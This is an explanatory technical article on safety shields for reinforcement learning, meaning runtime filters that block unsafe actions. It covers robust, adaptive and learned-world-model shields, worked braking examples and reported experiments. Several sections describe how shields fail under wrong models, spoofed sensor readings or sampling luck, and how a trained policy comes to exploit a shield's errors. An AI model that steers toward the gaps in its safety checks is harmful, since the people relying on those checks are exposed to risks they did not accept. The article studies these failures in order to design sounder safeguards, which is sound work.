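# Attacks on safety shields in reinforcement learning: wrong models, false observations and robust designs

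## What a safety shield guarantees, and on what conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward. Nothing in this loop keeps the agent from doing harm. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and penalizing bad outcomes makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out.

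A safety shield closes that gap from outside the policy, by checking each action the policy proposes at runtime and blocking or replacing those it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to prove properties of software and hardware. Control engineers had long built similar systems under names such as "safety filter" and "run time assurance". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g above Arizona. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

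That system worked without any account of why the pilot was flying at the ground, and shields are attractive for learned policies because they likewise don't depend on explaining the controller's behavior. A neural network may be far too complex to verify, but the shield around it can stay simple, and Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the shield gets no harder as the controller grows more complicated. Safety then depends on showing that the shield is correct and that its designers' assumptions hold.

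### Computing a shield

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent usually starts without P and does not need it to learn good behaviour.

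A shield does not require a model of the full process, but it does require some information about it in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. A safety specification is a rule whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, such as "the tank never overflows". "The parcel arrives some day" does not qualify, because however long the parcel has been missing, it could still arrive. The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that permits everything the real environment can do and possibly more.

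Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, while the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The abstraction leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. When the level runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

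To compute these limits, the algorithm turns the specification and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment, which has 602 states for the tank. It first marks the states that already violate the specification. Then it marks every state from which the environment can move to a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set, from which the shield can keep the system safe from then on, according to its model. For continuous motion, control engineers often describe this set by a barrier function, which is non-negative inside the set and negative outside it.

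The shield allows an action only if every outcome the model permits lies in the safe set. The system starts in this set, every state in the set has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the system in the set. It follows by induction that the system never leaves the safe set, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) spells out.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that for each action their shield refuses, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation. That environment may not be the real one, so the shield can refuse actions that are in fact safe. This is called conservatism, and it increases as the abstraction gets coarser.

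### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding (called "preemptive" in the 2017 paper), the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-shielding ("post-posed"), the agent chooses freely, and the shield either passes the action on or substitutes a safe one. Converting one into the other is mathematically simple. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) obtains a pre-shield from any post-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged.

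The practical differences lie mostly in training. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), several common algorithms have versions that do, but pre-shielding is awkward to integrate with algorithms that don't. Post-shielding works with any policy, even one that has finished training. But when the shield replaces the agent's action during training, it is unclear whether the reward should be credited to the proposed action or the executed one.

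Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or that action can be credited with the reward the substitute earned. With the credit, the best policy may well include proposing unsafe actions, since the agent isn't penalized for them. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing them. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the policy may have learned to depend on it.

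Krasowski and colleagues divide post-shielding into replacement, where the shield substitutes some safe action for an unsafe one, and projection, where it substitutes the nearest safe action. They compared both with pre-shielding on a simulated inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Because methods of this kind assume a valid model, the comparison is much more informative about learning performance than about how well the guarantee holds when the model is wrong.

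### A vehicle and an obstacle

One example is simple enough to carry through all the cases that follow. A vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². It needs 20/8 = 2.5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, and so covers 25 metres. In general the stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is

d = v² / (2a), here 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

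At this speed, a vehicle 10 metres from the obstacle still satisfies the specification because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues, who discuss the same case with a car and a wall, distinguish the constraint set (all states in which the car has not hit the wall) from the safe set (all states in which it can still stop in time). For the vehicle, the safe set contains exactly the states in which the remaining distance is at least v²/(2a).

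The shield therefore does not intervene beyond 25 metres and forces full braking at 25 metres, whether the policy is cautious or reckless. A real shield checks at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks, so the shield would brake at any reading below 27 metres. The example here uses 25 metres for simplicity.

### The guarantee and its three premises

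Written out in full, the guarantee is a conditional. A shielded system that starts in the safe set will keep to its safety specification, provided that:

1. the shield's model covers the real dynamics;
2. the state the shield reads is the true state;
3. the risk the shield permits at each step stays, in sum, within the total its designers intended.

Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it over-approximates the real system, meaning that everything the real system can do also occurs in the model. They consider provable safety unattainable without such a model. On a wet road, the example vehicle may brake at only 6 m/s² and so need 33 metres to stop. If the shield starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, which is correct according to its model, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

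The guarantee of the 2017 construction depends heavily on the model. If the environment ever does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts that run as won for the shield, whatever happens next. This rule is reasonable because no strategy can win against an environment that is free to do anything. But after a single such event, the construction gives the shield no basis for refusing any action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove that a violation can occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be incorrect.

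A shield that tolerates no risk needs a correct list of the transitions that can happen, but not their probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise notes that a shielded agent may break the specification if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the true one. The usual remedy is to enlarge the list. Hobbs and colleagues add a bounded disturbance term to the equations of motion and require safety for every value it can take. In the braking example, the designers would plan for 6 m/s² and brake at 33 metres on every road, which is 8 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one.

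The condition on the state is easy to overlook because much of the theory assumes it. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, take the state to be fully observable with bounded precision. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can rule out a state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vehicle's sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the vehicle starts braking when the sensor reads 25 metres but the obstacle is only 20 metres away. It then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even if the brakes and the model of them are perfect.

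A false reading can also make the shield itself dangerous. In the F-16 system, a fault in the inertial navigation could in principle make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground, so its designers made the system check its inputs and stay inactive if a supporting subsystem had failed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for state estimates that are up to date and have justified error bounds. It also warns that a failure in a shared estimator can disable both the policy and its safeguard. A second layer of protection that reads the same sensor as the first adds no protection against faults in that sensor.

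A shield that permits no risk meets the third condition automatically, because the risk is zero at every step. Such a shield is impractical in many environments. Wind gusts and component failures are rare but always possible, so a shield that refused every action with any chance of a bad outcome would refuse nearly everything. Designers then set a threshold for the risk, but depending on how the shield applies it, the total risk can still exceed the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 0.1 on the total probability of failure. At each step the agent can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. Their shield checks only whether the agent can still stay within the limit by behaving as safely as possible from then on. This is true at every step, so the shield allows the risky action all four times, and the probability of failure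 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

The paper openly accepts this, arguing that a shield that tracked past risks would tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Heck and colleagues are more critical, writing that a common family of shields that judge each step's risk on its own does not guarantee any safety.

### Three sources of pressure

An error in a shield may do no harm for years if nothing drives the system towards the states where the error matters. Three things can drive it there, and they differ in what they control and what information they have.

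An outsider who tampers with sensors can change what the shield reads, but not the vehicle's physics or the shield's code. Cautious analyses assume that this attacker knows everything about the policy, the perception software and the shield, so that safety does not depend on keeping them secret. They have to limit how much the attacker can change a reading, because a reading that could take any value would carry no information about the state. *GUARDIAN* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for a safety filter that protects systems whose perception model is under attack. The filter works with the set of states the system might be in. The theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set as long as one direction of control is safe for all of these possible states and their set does not grow too large. Engineers can check one of the underlying assumptions beforehand and the other only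 while the system is running. If the example vehicle's sensor can be off by at most 5 metres, by the same reasoning it must brake at a reading of 30.

The game used to compute a shield treats the environment, such as another road user or the weather, as an opponent that controls only its own moves. This opponent knows the current state, and in some versions also the action the agent has just chosen, and picks the worst response the model permits. The environment doesn't have to be hostile in reality, since the opponent is a device for computing the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues tested this approach with two drones in a grid world, where the second drone in the shield's model actively tried to collide with the first. The shielded agent never violated safety and learned its delivery task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent ended up with a similar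 reward after many collisions. In robust Markov decision processes, the basis of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponent also chooses among transition probabilities.

This worst case includes only behavior the model allows. If a drone can fly faster than the model assumes, the guarantee doesn't cover it, however pessimistic the game is. Designers sometimes narrow the guarantee further. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. This definition is sensible for assigning blame, but a passenger can still be harmed in a collision that it permits.

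The policy itself is the least obvious of the three. It controls only the actions it proposes, but training is enough to make it exploit the shield's errors, even if it has no knowledge of how the shield works and no intention to get round it. Whenever the shield wrongly allows a profitable action, the agent collects the reward and becomes more likely to repeat the action. In a second experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a parcel in gusty wind. It learned to fly all the way round a building when the shield permitted no risk, and to take the shorter path between the buildings when the shield permitted a risk of a few per cent. The designers had meant to allow that risk, and the wind in the simulation matched the shield's model. If the model had understated the wind in the gap, training would have led the drone there at a higher risk than the shield was meant to allow.

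A shield's error rate under random or casual testing is a poor guide to its error rate in use. A shield that is wrong in one state out of a thousand will look reliable when tested with a policy that acts at random, but it may fail on every run with a policy for which that state is the quickest way to a reward.

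## Shields built from estimated transition probabilities

A wrong braking rate alone made the example shield fail on the wet road. Worn brakes that slow the vehicle at only 5 m/s² would be worse. The vehicle would need 40 metres to stop, so if it began braking 25 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12 m/s.

Transition probabilities are harder to get right than a braking rate, which engineers can measure and add a margin to. Designers have to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of trials, and chance alone will make some of the estimates wrong.

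### Luck in the data

Suppose the vehicle's route crosses an icy bridge where it sometimes skids off the road. Engineers drive over the bridge 50 times and record no skids. The natural estimate of the skid probability is 0/50, or zero. This point estimate is a single value with no allowance for sampling error, so a shield that relies on it treats the bridge as perfectly safe.

Fifty crossings without a skid are weak evidence that the crossing is safe. If the true skid probability is q, the chance of 50 clean crossings is (1 − q)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, the highest skid probability the data don't rule out at that level. At a skid rate of 5.8%, a vehicle that makes 30 crossings has an 83% chance of skidding at least once.

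Suppose there are 100 such bridges, all with a true skid rate of 5.8%, and engineers test each one 50 times. By the same arithmetic, about five bridges will show no skids. If the shield permits a 1% risk per crossing, it blocks every bridge with even one recorded skid (1 in 50 is 2%) and leaves only those five open. A policy rewarded for reaching the far side will then always use one of those five. The shield therefore underestimates the risk of every crossing the policy makes, even if the estimates are right on average across all 100 bridges.

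### Intervals instead of point estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, replaces each point estimate with an interval and requires safety for every value inside it. The method first samples every action in every state of a simulator. If k out of N samples of action a in state s lead to state s′, the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives a lower and an upper bound on P(s, a, s′). The probability that the true value lies outside these bounds is at most τ, which the designers choose. For no skids in 50 crossings and τ = 5%, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. The upper end would be 5.8% if the formula did not reserve half of τ for errors at the lower end.

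The shield uses all the intervals at once, so all of them have to be right. With ψ intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most ψ × τ, so the designers divide their total error allowance by the number of possible transitions. One of the paper's test environments is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. If any cell might follow any other, there are 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions, and an overall confidence of 95% leaves each of them a τ of about two in ten million. For an event that never occurs in 50 samples, the upper bound then rises from 7.1% to about 28%. With 20,000 samples it falls below 0.1%. Equally tight intervals therefore need more samples, but the correction solves the problem of the 100 bridges, because the 95% confidence covers all the intervals at once, whichever bridge the policy ends up using.

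Sampling never brings the upper bound on an unseen transition's probability down to zero, so the data alone can never rule out a jump from any cell straight onto a bomb. The designers therefore also need to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose this minimum is 1%. Once the lower bounds for the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 99%, any other outcome would have a probability below 1%, so the model can leave the unseen ones out.

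### The game and the robust Bellman operator

These intervals define a robust Markov decision process, in which the shield's imagined adversary also chooses the transition probabilities. After the agent picks an action, the adversary picks any probabilities within the intervals for that action, and the next state is drawn at random from them. The adversary knows the full history and may pick different probabilities on each visit to the same state.

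To build the shield, the method computes a number β(s) for each state s. This is an upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. The tool for this is the robust Bellman operator B, which takes one set of values β and returns a new one. If U is the set of states in which a violation has already happened, then

(Bβ)(s) = 1, if s is in U;

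(Bβ)(s) = min over a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ], otherwise.

In the formula, β(s′) is the current bound for a possible next state s′. The sum averages these bounds using the probabilities μ(s′), which gives the risk of the action if the adversary chooses μ. The maximum over 𝒫(s, a), the set of all distributions that fit the intervals, selects the adversary's choice with the highest risk. The minimum then selects the agent's safest action.

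For example, an action may keep the vehicle on the road (β = 0), put it on the verge (β = 0.2) or land it in the ditch (β = 1). The probability intervals are 70–90% for the road, 10–30% for the verge and 0–5% for the ditch. The adversary can't set both bad outcomes to their maximum, because the probability of staying on the road must be at least 70%. The worst choice is 5% for the ditch and the remaining 25% for the verge, which gives a risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10. With point estimates of 80%, 20% and 0%, the same action would have a risk of 0.04.

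The shield can use approximate worst-case values, as long as (Bβ)(s) ≤ β(s) in every state. If this holds and the agent takes the minimizing action, the expected value of β can't rise from one step to the next, whatever the adversary does. Since β equals 1 once a violation has happened, the probability of a violation is at most the value of β at the start. The designers set a limit p on the total probability of a violation, and the construction works if β at the start is no higher than p. The shield then restricts the agent's choices by tracking a violation budget, which is explained in a later section.

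The paper proves that this shield is sound and optimal. "Sound" means that every policy that obeys the shield violates the specification with probability at most p against every adversary. Soundness alone is not enough, because a shield that permitted only full braking could be sound but useless. "Optimal" means that for every policy that is safe against all adversaries, some policy that obeys the shield earns the same return.

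If β is only approximate, the loss in return is at most 2Rε, where R is the largest possible total return and ε = d / (d + p − β(start)). Here d is the largest gap between β and the exact worst-case value. For example, if d is 0.001 and the margin p − β(start) is 0.049, then ε is 0.02 and the loss is at most 4% of R.

If the shield uses a coarse model, optimality requires that the history of coarse states determine the real state. The shield is also optimal only relative to policies that are safe for every model in the set, so it can still restrict a policy that is safe in the real world but unsafe for another model in the set. The shield becomes less conservative as more samples narrow the intervals.

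The guarantee holds for the real system if every interval contains the true transition probability, and the experiments set the confidence in this at 95%. The remaining 5% chance of unlucky data is in addition to the risk p that the shield permits. With p = 5%, the chance that an interval misses the true value or that a run becomes unsafe may be nearly 10%. The permitted risk applies to each run separately, but an unlucky data set can make every run with that shield riskier than intended.

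### What happened in the experiments

The researchers tested the method in six small simulated environments: two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. They compared a shield that had the true probabilities, a shield that used point estimates, and two robust shields, one given a list of the possible transitions and the other given only a minimum probability. The three shields that learned from data received between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

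Pacman collects coins on a 7 × 10 map while a ghost moves towards him with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise moves at random. The shield has to keep the probability of ever meeting the ghost below 5%. In a slippery version, where 10% of Pacman's moves go in the wrong direction, the limit is 50%. The map's 28 free cells allow 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins, but the coins don't affect safety, so the shield's model leaves them out and has only 4,624 states.

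With small and moderate numbers of samples, the point-estimate shield frequently fell short of the required safety level, often while earning high returns, as in Pacman. One would expect both results if the policy had found the actions whose risk the data understated. The robust shields met the required level wherever the researchers could build them. They couldn't build one for slippery Pacman with few samples, because the intervals were so wide that no policy satisfied the limit in the worst case.

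At small sample sizes, the robust shields were much safer than the specification required, which lowered their return. As the number of samples increased, their return rose until it was close to that of the shield with the true probabilities.

These results support the theory, but the safety measurements are coarse. Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, and the researchers repeated training with three random seeds. In one version of the bomb grid, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps, and it must obey this rule with 99% probability. A policy that obeys it 95% of the time would get through 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment for limits this strict.

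The method also needs a simulator in which designers can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Without one, they have to run those dangerous trials in the real world to estimate the transition probabilities.

### Learning the model while the system runs

Several groups have built shields that update their model during operation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) deals mainly with environments that change. Its shield overrides a traffic-light controller when the queues in the two directions become too unequal. The shield estimates transition probabilities by counting outcomes. Before adding each new observation, it multiplies the old counts by a factor λ below 1, so that old data gradually lose weight. In a simulated junction, one road's share of the arriving cars jumped to 65% after 500 seconds. The shields cut waiting times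 by orders of magnitude compared with the fixed controller, both there and in a simulation of part of Helsinki where a blocked highway sent traffic through side streets.

This shield minimizes an average cost and gives no bound on the probability of a bad event. Such a bound would be hard to add because discounting leaves so little data. The past observations of an action have a total weight of at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and about 1.4 for λ = 0.3, the value in the main experiment. This little data is enough to follow a queue of cars, but even ten crossings without a skid are compatible with a skid rate of up to 26%.

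*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts without a model and learns a finite-state one from the agent's experience. The shield groups similar situations and blocks actions that have caused trouble in any situation in the same group. It treats untried actions as safe, because the agent could hardly learn otherwise. Safety is therefore assured only in the limit, once the agent has explored all the actions still open to it.

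The shield cut the number of bad training episodes by about 77% in a car-racing task. In a grid where a robot had to avoid the walls and a second robot, the average number of bad episodes only fell from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controller in the grid was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for one trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield had also blocked useful moves that resembled harmful ones.

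The newest of these designs combines running updates with intervals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent learns under a shield, and every 1,000 episodes the system re-estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield permits an action if the agent could still get through the next 100 steps safely with at least 95% probability. When no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest.

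Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. The robust choice is more cautious, but it causes a problem when the shield refines its estimates as the agent acts. An untried action has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it just as it would block an action with a known high risk. The agent then never tries the action, so the interval never narrows.

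To address this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action in 5% of its training steps, chosen from all actions including the blocked ones. Without this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of their five environments. However, the shield doesn't protect the agent in those steps, which is hard to accept if a single action can wreck the machine.

Even with the exception, the agent explored less than it would have with a perfect model. In an environment where it earns rewards by flying close to a gravity well, an unshielded agent earned 30.35 on average, but 99.2% of episodes had an unsafe outcome. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but the agent earned only 8.27.

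Robust estimates did not always lead to safer policies. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found a mediocre route early on and gathered most of its data there. As the probability intervals along that route narrowed, the shield classified it as safer than the unexplored alternatives and then kept the agent on it, even where a safer route may have existed. Updating the shield more often increased the share of unsafe episodes, which was 12.9% with updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% with updates every 2,000.

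Point estimates did badly for a different reason. The estimator in this study initially assumes that all possible outcomes are equally likely, so it assigns a 50% risk of death to an untried step with two possible outcomes, one of them fatal. With this shield, an agent that had to get around a predator hardly left its starting area. Point estimates can be far too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, depending on what the estimator assumes before it has data.

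### Proved shields with unknown parameters

Exploration is less of a problem if engineers know the equations of motion except for a few numbers. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u. Both θ and φ are unknown, but the shield has a lower bound θ_low on θ and an upper bound φ_high on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to slow at a rate of at least θ_low × B − φ_high, and the shield uses this rate to compute the stopping distance.

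For the example vehicle, B is 8 m/s². With the cautious initial bounds θ ≥ 0.7 and φ ≤ 0.6, the guaranteed deceleration is 5 m/s² and the shield brakes at 40 metres. If measurements later show that θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 7.5 m/s² and the shield can wait until 26.7 metres to brake. The vehicle can collect these measurements during ordinary driving, without doing anything dangerous.

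The designers prove in advance that the shield is safe for any values of the bounds, as long as they are true. At runtime only the bounds change. Measurements are noisy, so each update has a small chance of producing a false bound. The designers limit the sum of these chances, for instance to one in a million, and the system subtracts each update's chance from that limit. When nothing is left, the system stops updating the bounds and the shield keeps using the last ones.

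A learned component can decide which measurements to average and how much of the allowance to use on them. Feng and colleagues don't give it the measured values, and they use each measurement in at most one control cycle. Otherwise training could favour the measurements that happened to make the brakes look good, the same selection effect as with the 100 bridges.

In the simulations, agents with the adaptive shield never crashed, either during training or afterwards. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an unshielded agent crashed 987 times on average during 400,000 training steps and 25 times in 10,000 steps of testing. The adaptive shield barely reduced the agent's return in this task (6.6, against 6.7 without a shield), while a fixed shield with the initial bounds reduced it to 4.5.

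The guarantee applies to what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, which meets two conditions. Every movement the real system can make, from any state that satisfies the shield's assumptions, must be one that the equations allow for some fixed values of the unknowns. The measurement noise must also follow the distribution that the designers specified. If the brakes respond with a delay that the equations leave out, the environment is not compatible, and the proof doesn't cover it however many measurements the shield collects. The absence of crashes in simulation is evidence that the method works in compatible environments, but engineers have to determine whether a given train or aircraft meets the conditions.

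### When the true dynamics lie outside the set

A robust shield's 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. The true dynamics can also lie outside the set of transition probabilities the shield considers for reasons that more data won't fix. If the simulator differs from the real road, 20,000 samples only give a very precise estimate of the simulator. The assumed minimum probability may also be too high. Designers who assume 1% will drop an unseen transition whose real probability is 0.1%, but over 1,000 steps with that risk, the transition has a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

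A small model error adds limited risk over a short run. If the true probability of any event in a single step differs by at most η from its value under some distribution in the set, the probability of a violation over T steps can exceed the limit p by at most T × η. With p = 5%, an error of 0.1 percentage points and 100 steps, the probability of a violation is at most 15%. With 1,000 steps, the bound is above 100% and gives no guarantee.

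The robust model also handles some change over time. Its imagined adversary may pick new probabilities at every step, so the shield stays sound while the true probabilities drift, provided they stay inside the set. More data narrow the intervals, which makes drift more likely to take the true probabilities outside them. If the vehicle skids in 10% of trials, the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6% after 100 trials and from 9.6% to 10.4% after 20,000. If a cold winter then raises the true rate to 12%, only the interval from 100 trials still contains it. Designers who expect change would have to widen the intervals and accept a more conservative shield.

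The adaptive designs don't automatically do better. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment and give old and new observations equal weight in their counts. In the shield by Feng and colleagues, the bounds on a fixed unknown such as θ can only tighten within a run. If the example vehicle's brakes overheat after the shield has moved its braking point to 26.7 metres, and the true deceleration falls back to 5 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s. Pranger and colleagues discount old data but don't bound the risk.

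Feng and colleagues also show how a shield can discount old data and keep its guarantee. In another of their examples, the slope of the track varies along the route and the shield has no map of it. The designers assume that the effect of the slope on acceleration changes by at most k per metre. A measurement from x metres back then still gives a valid bound if the shield adds a margin of k × x. If k is 0.01 m/s² per metre, a measurement from 100 metres back needs a margin of 1 m/s², and one from much further back is worthless. This method requires the designers to know in advance how fast conditions can change.

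## Shields that rely on a learned world model

Feng and colleagues could set a margin per metre because their shield works with physical quantities such as speed and slope. For many tasks, nobody has the equations. For example, it is hard to write equations that predict when pulling out a block will make a tower collapse, and the robot may have little more than camera images as input. A shield for such a task needs a model learned from data.

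He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced "latent shielding" in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* Before each action, their shield samples several possible futures from a learned model, and it overrides the action if the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantees of earlier shields, since an inaccurate model leads the shield to label safe states as unsafe and unsafe states as safe. They also leave the shield off at the start of training so that it can't block the exploration that would correct its errors.

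### From camera images to a safety value

A latent world model consists mainly of an encoder, which compresses an observation into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state z, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In one of the robot-arm simulations described below, two colour images of 128 × 128 pixels (98,304 numbers) and seven readings from the arm become a latent state of 1,536 numbers. Training adjusts both parts so that the predicted latent state matches the one the encoder computes from the next observation. The dynamics model can then run without a camera by taking each prediction as its next input. Researchers call the resulting sequence an imagined future.

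The shield also needs a classifier ℓ(z), trained on recordings with failure labels, which is negative for failures and positive otherwise. From this it computes a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the dynamics model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ along the imagined future if the robot acts as safely as it can. If ℓ were the example vehicle's distance to the obstacle, V would be 5 at a distance of 30 metres, because full braking would stop the vehicle 5 metres before the obstacle. At 20 metres, V would be negative. According to the model, the safe set contains all states where V is not negative.

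Nobody can compute V exactly over 1,536 numbers, so researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning in the imagined futures. The training also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V. At runtime, the shield predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. If V at that state exceeds a small margin, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy.

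With a learned world model, the first two premises of the guarantee depend on the same trained system. Its encoder estimates the state and its dynamics model makes the predictions, so errors in both carry over to V.

### The car that jumped out of danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how such a shield can fail, using a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a circular region and a rectangular one, but the training data contained no trips into the rectangle. When the model predicted a path into the rectangle, the imagined car entered it and then suddenly appeared in a safe state elsewhere.

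V is the lowest value along an imagined future, so it can stay positive when that future continues from a safe place. The error then spreads backwards to the states from which the car could steer into the rectangle, and the shield lets it drive in. The fallback policy makes matters worse because it looks for the action with the highest V, which favours actions whose safety the model overestimates. This is the same selection effect as with the 100 bridges, but here it affects the policy that the shield uses to correct unsafe actions.

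A detector has to check the current latent state and the action together, because the car's jump has no precedent in the data. Checking only whether the predicted latent state looks unfamiliar is little help, because the state the car lands in is ordinary.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy starts with an ensemble of small networks (five for the robot arm) that each predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions converge where data are plentiful but can differ where there are none.

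Each network outputs a mean and a variance, so its prediction is a bell curve. The uncertainty score compares how spread out these curves are together and separately:

u = H(average of all the curves) − average of H(each curve)

H is an entropy, a measure of spread. The subtraction removes the noise inherent in the environment. For two networks that predict a single number with the same variance, u is 0 if their means coincide, however large the variance is. If the means are four standard deviations apart, u is 0.67, close to the two-network maximum of 0.69.

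The researchers then set a threshold ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error limits from held-out data. For each of 100 held-out runs of a simulated task, they found the score that 95% of the steps stay below. They sorted these 100 values and used the 96th smallest as ε. For a new run from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps exceed ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't establish what share of unfamiliar situations the score will catch.

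Finally, the shield replaces ℓ(z) with min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }, where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε, so an uncertain prediction counts as a failure. V then accounts for this failure in advance, and the robot turns away before it reaches unfamiliar territory. In the same way, the example vehicle would brake for a fog bank as if it were a wall. If even the fallback action has a score above ε, the robot can halt and ask for help.

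In one test, the car's training data contained 1,000 careful trips and only 50 random ones. An ordinary latent shield classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the uncertainty-aware shield. With 500 random trips, the two were equally accurate, so the uncertainty-aware shield helps most when data on failures are scarce.

A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of attempts without a shield, 30% with the ordinary latent shield and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware shield intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and 8% of attempts with it ended in neither success nor failure. With a second policy, trained by imitation, the ordinary shield raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware shield cut it to 15%, but 28% of attempts ran out of time.

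The researchers used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary shield and in 8% with the new one. However, the recorded actions don't adapt when the shield intervenes, and the test included only failures, so it doesn't show how many good moves the shield would have blocked.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

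Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the car simulation that made the car drive 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

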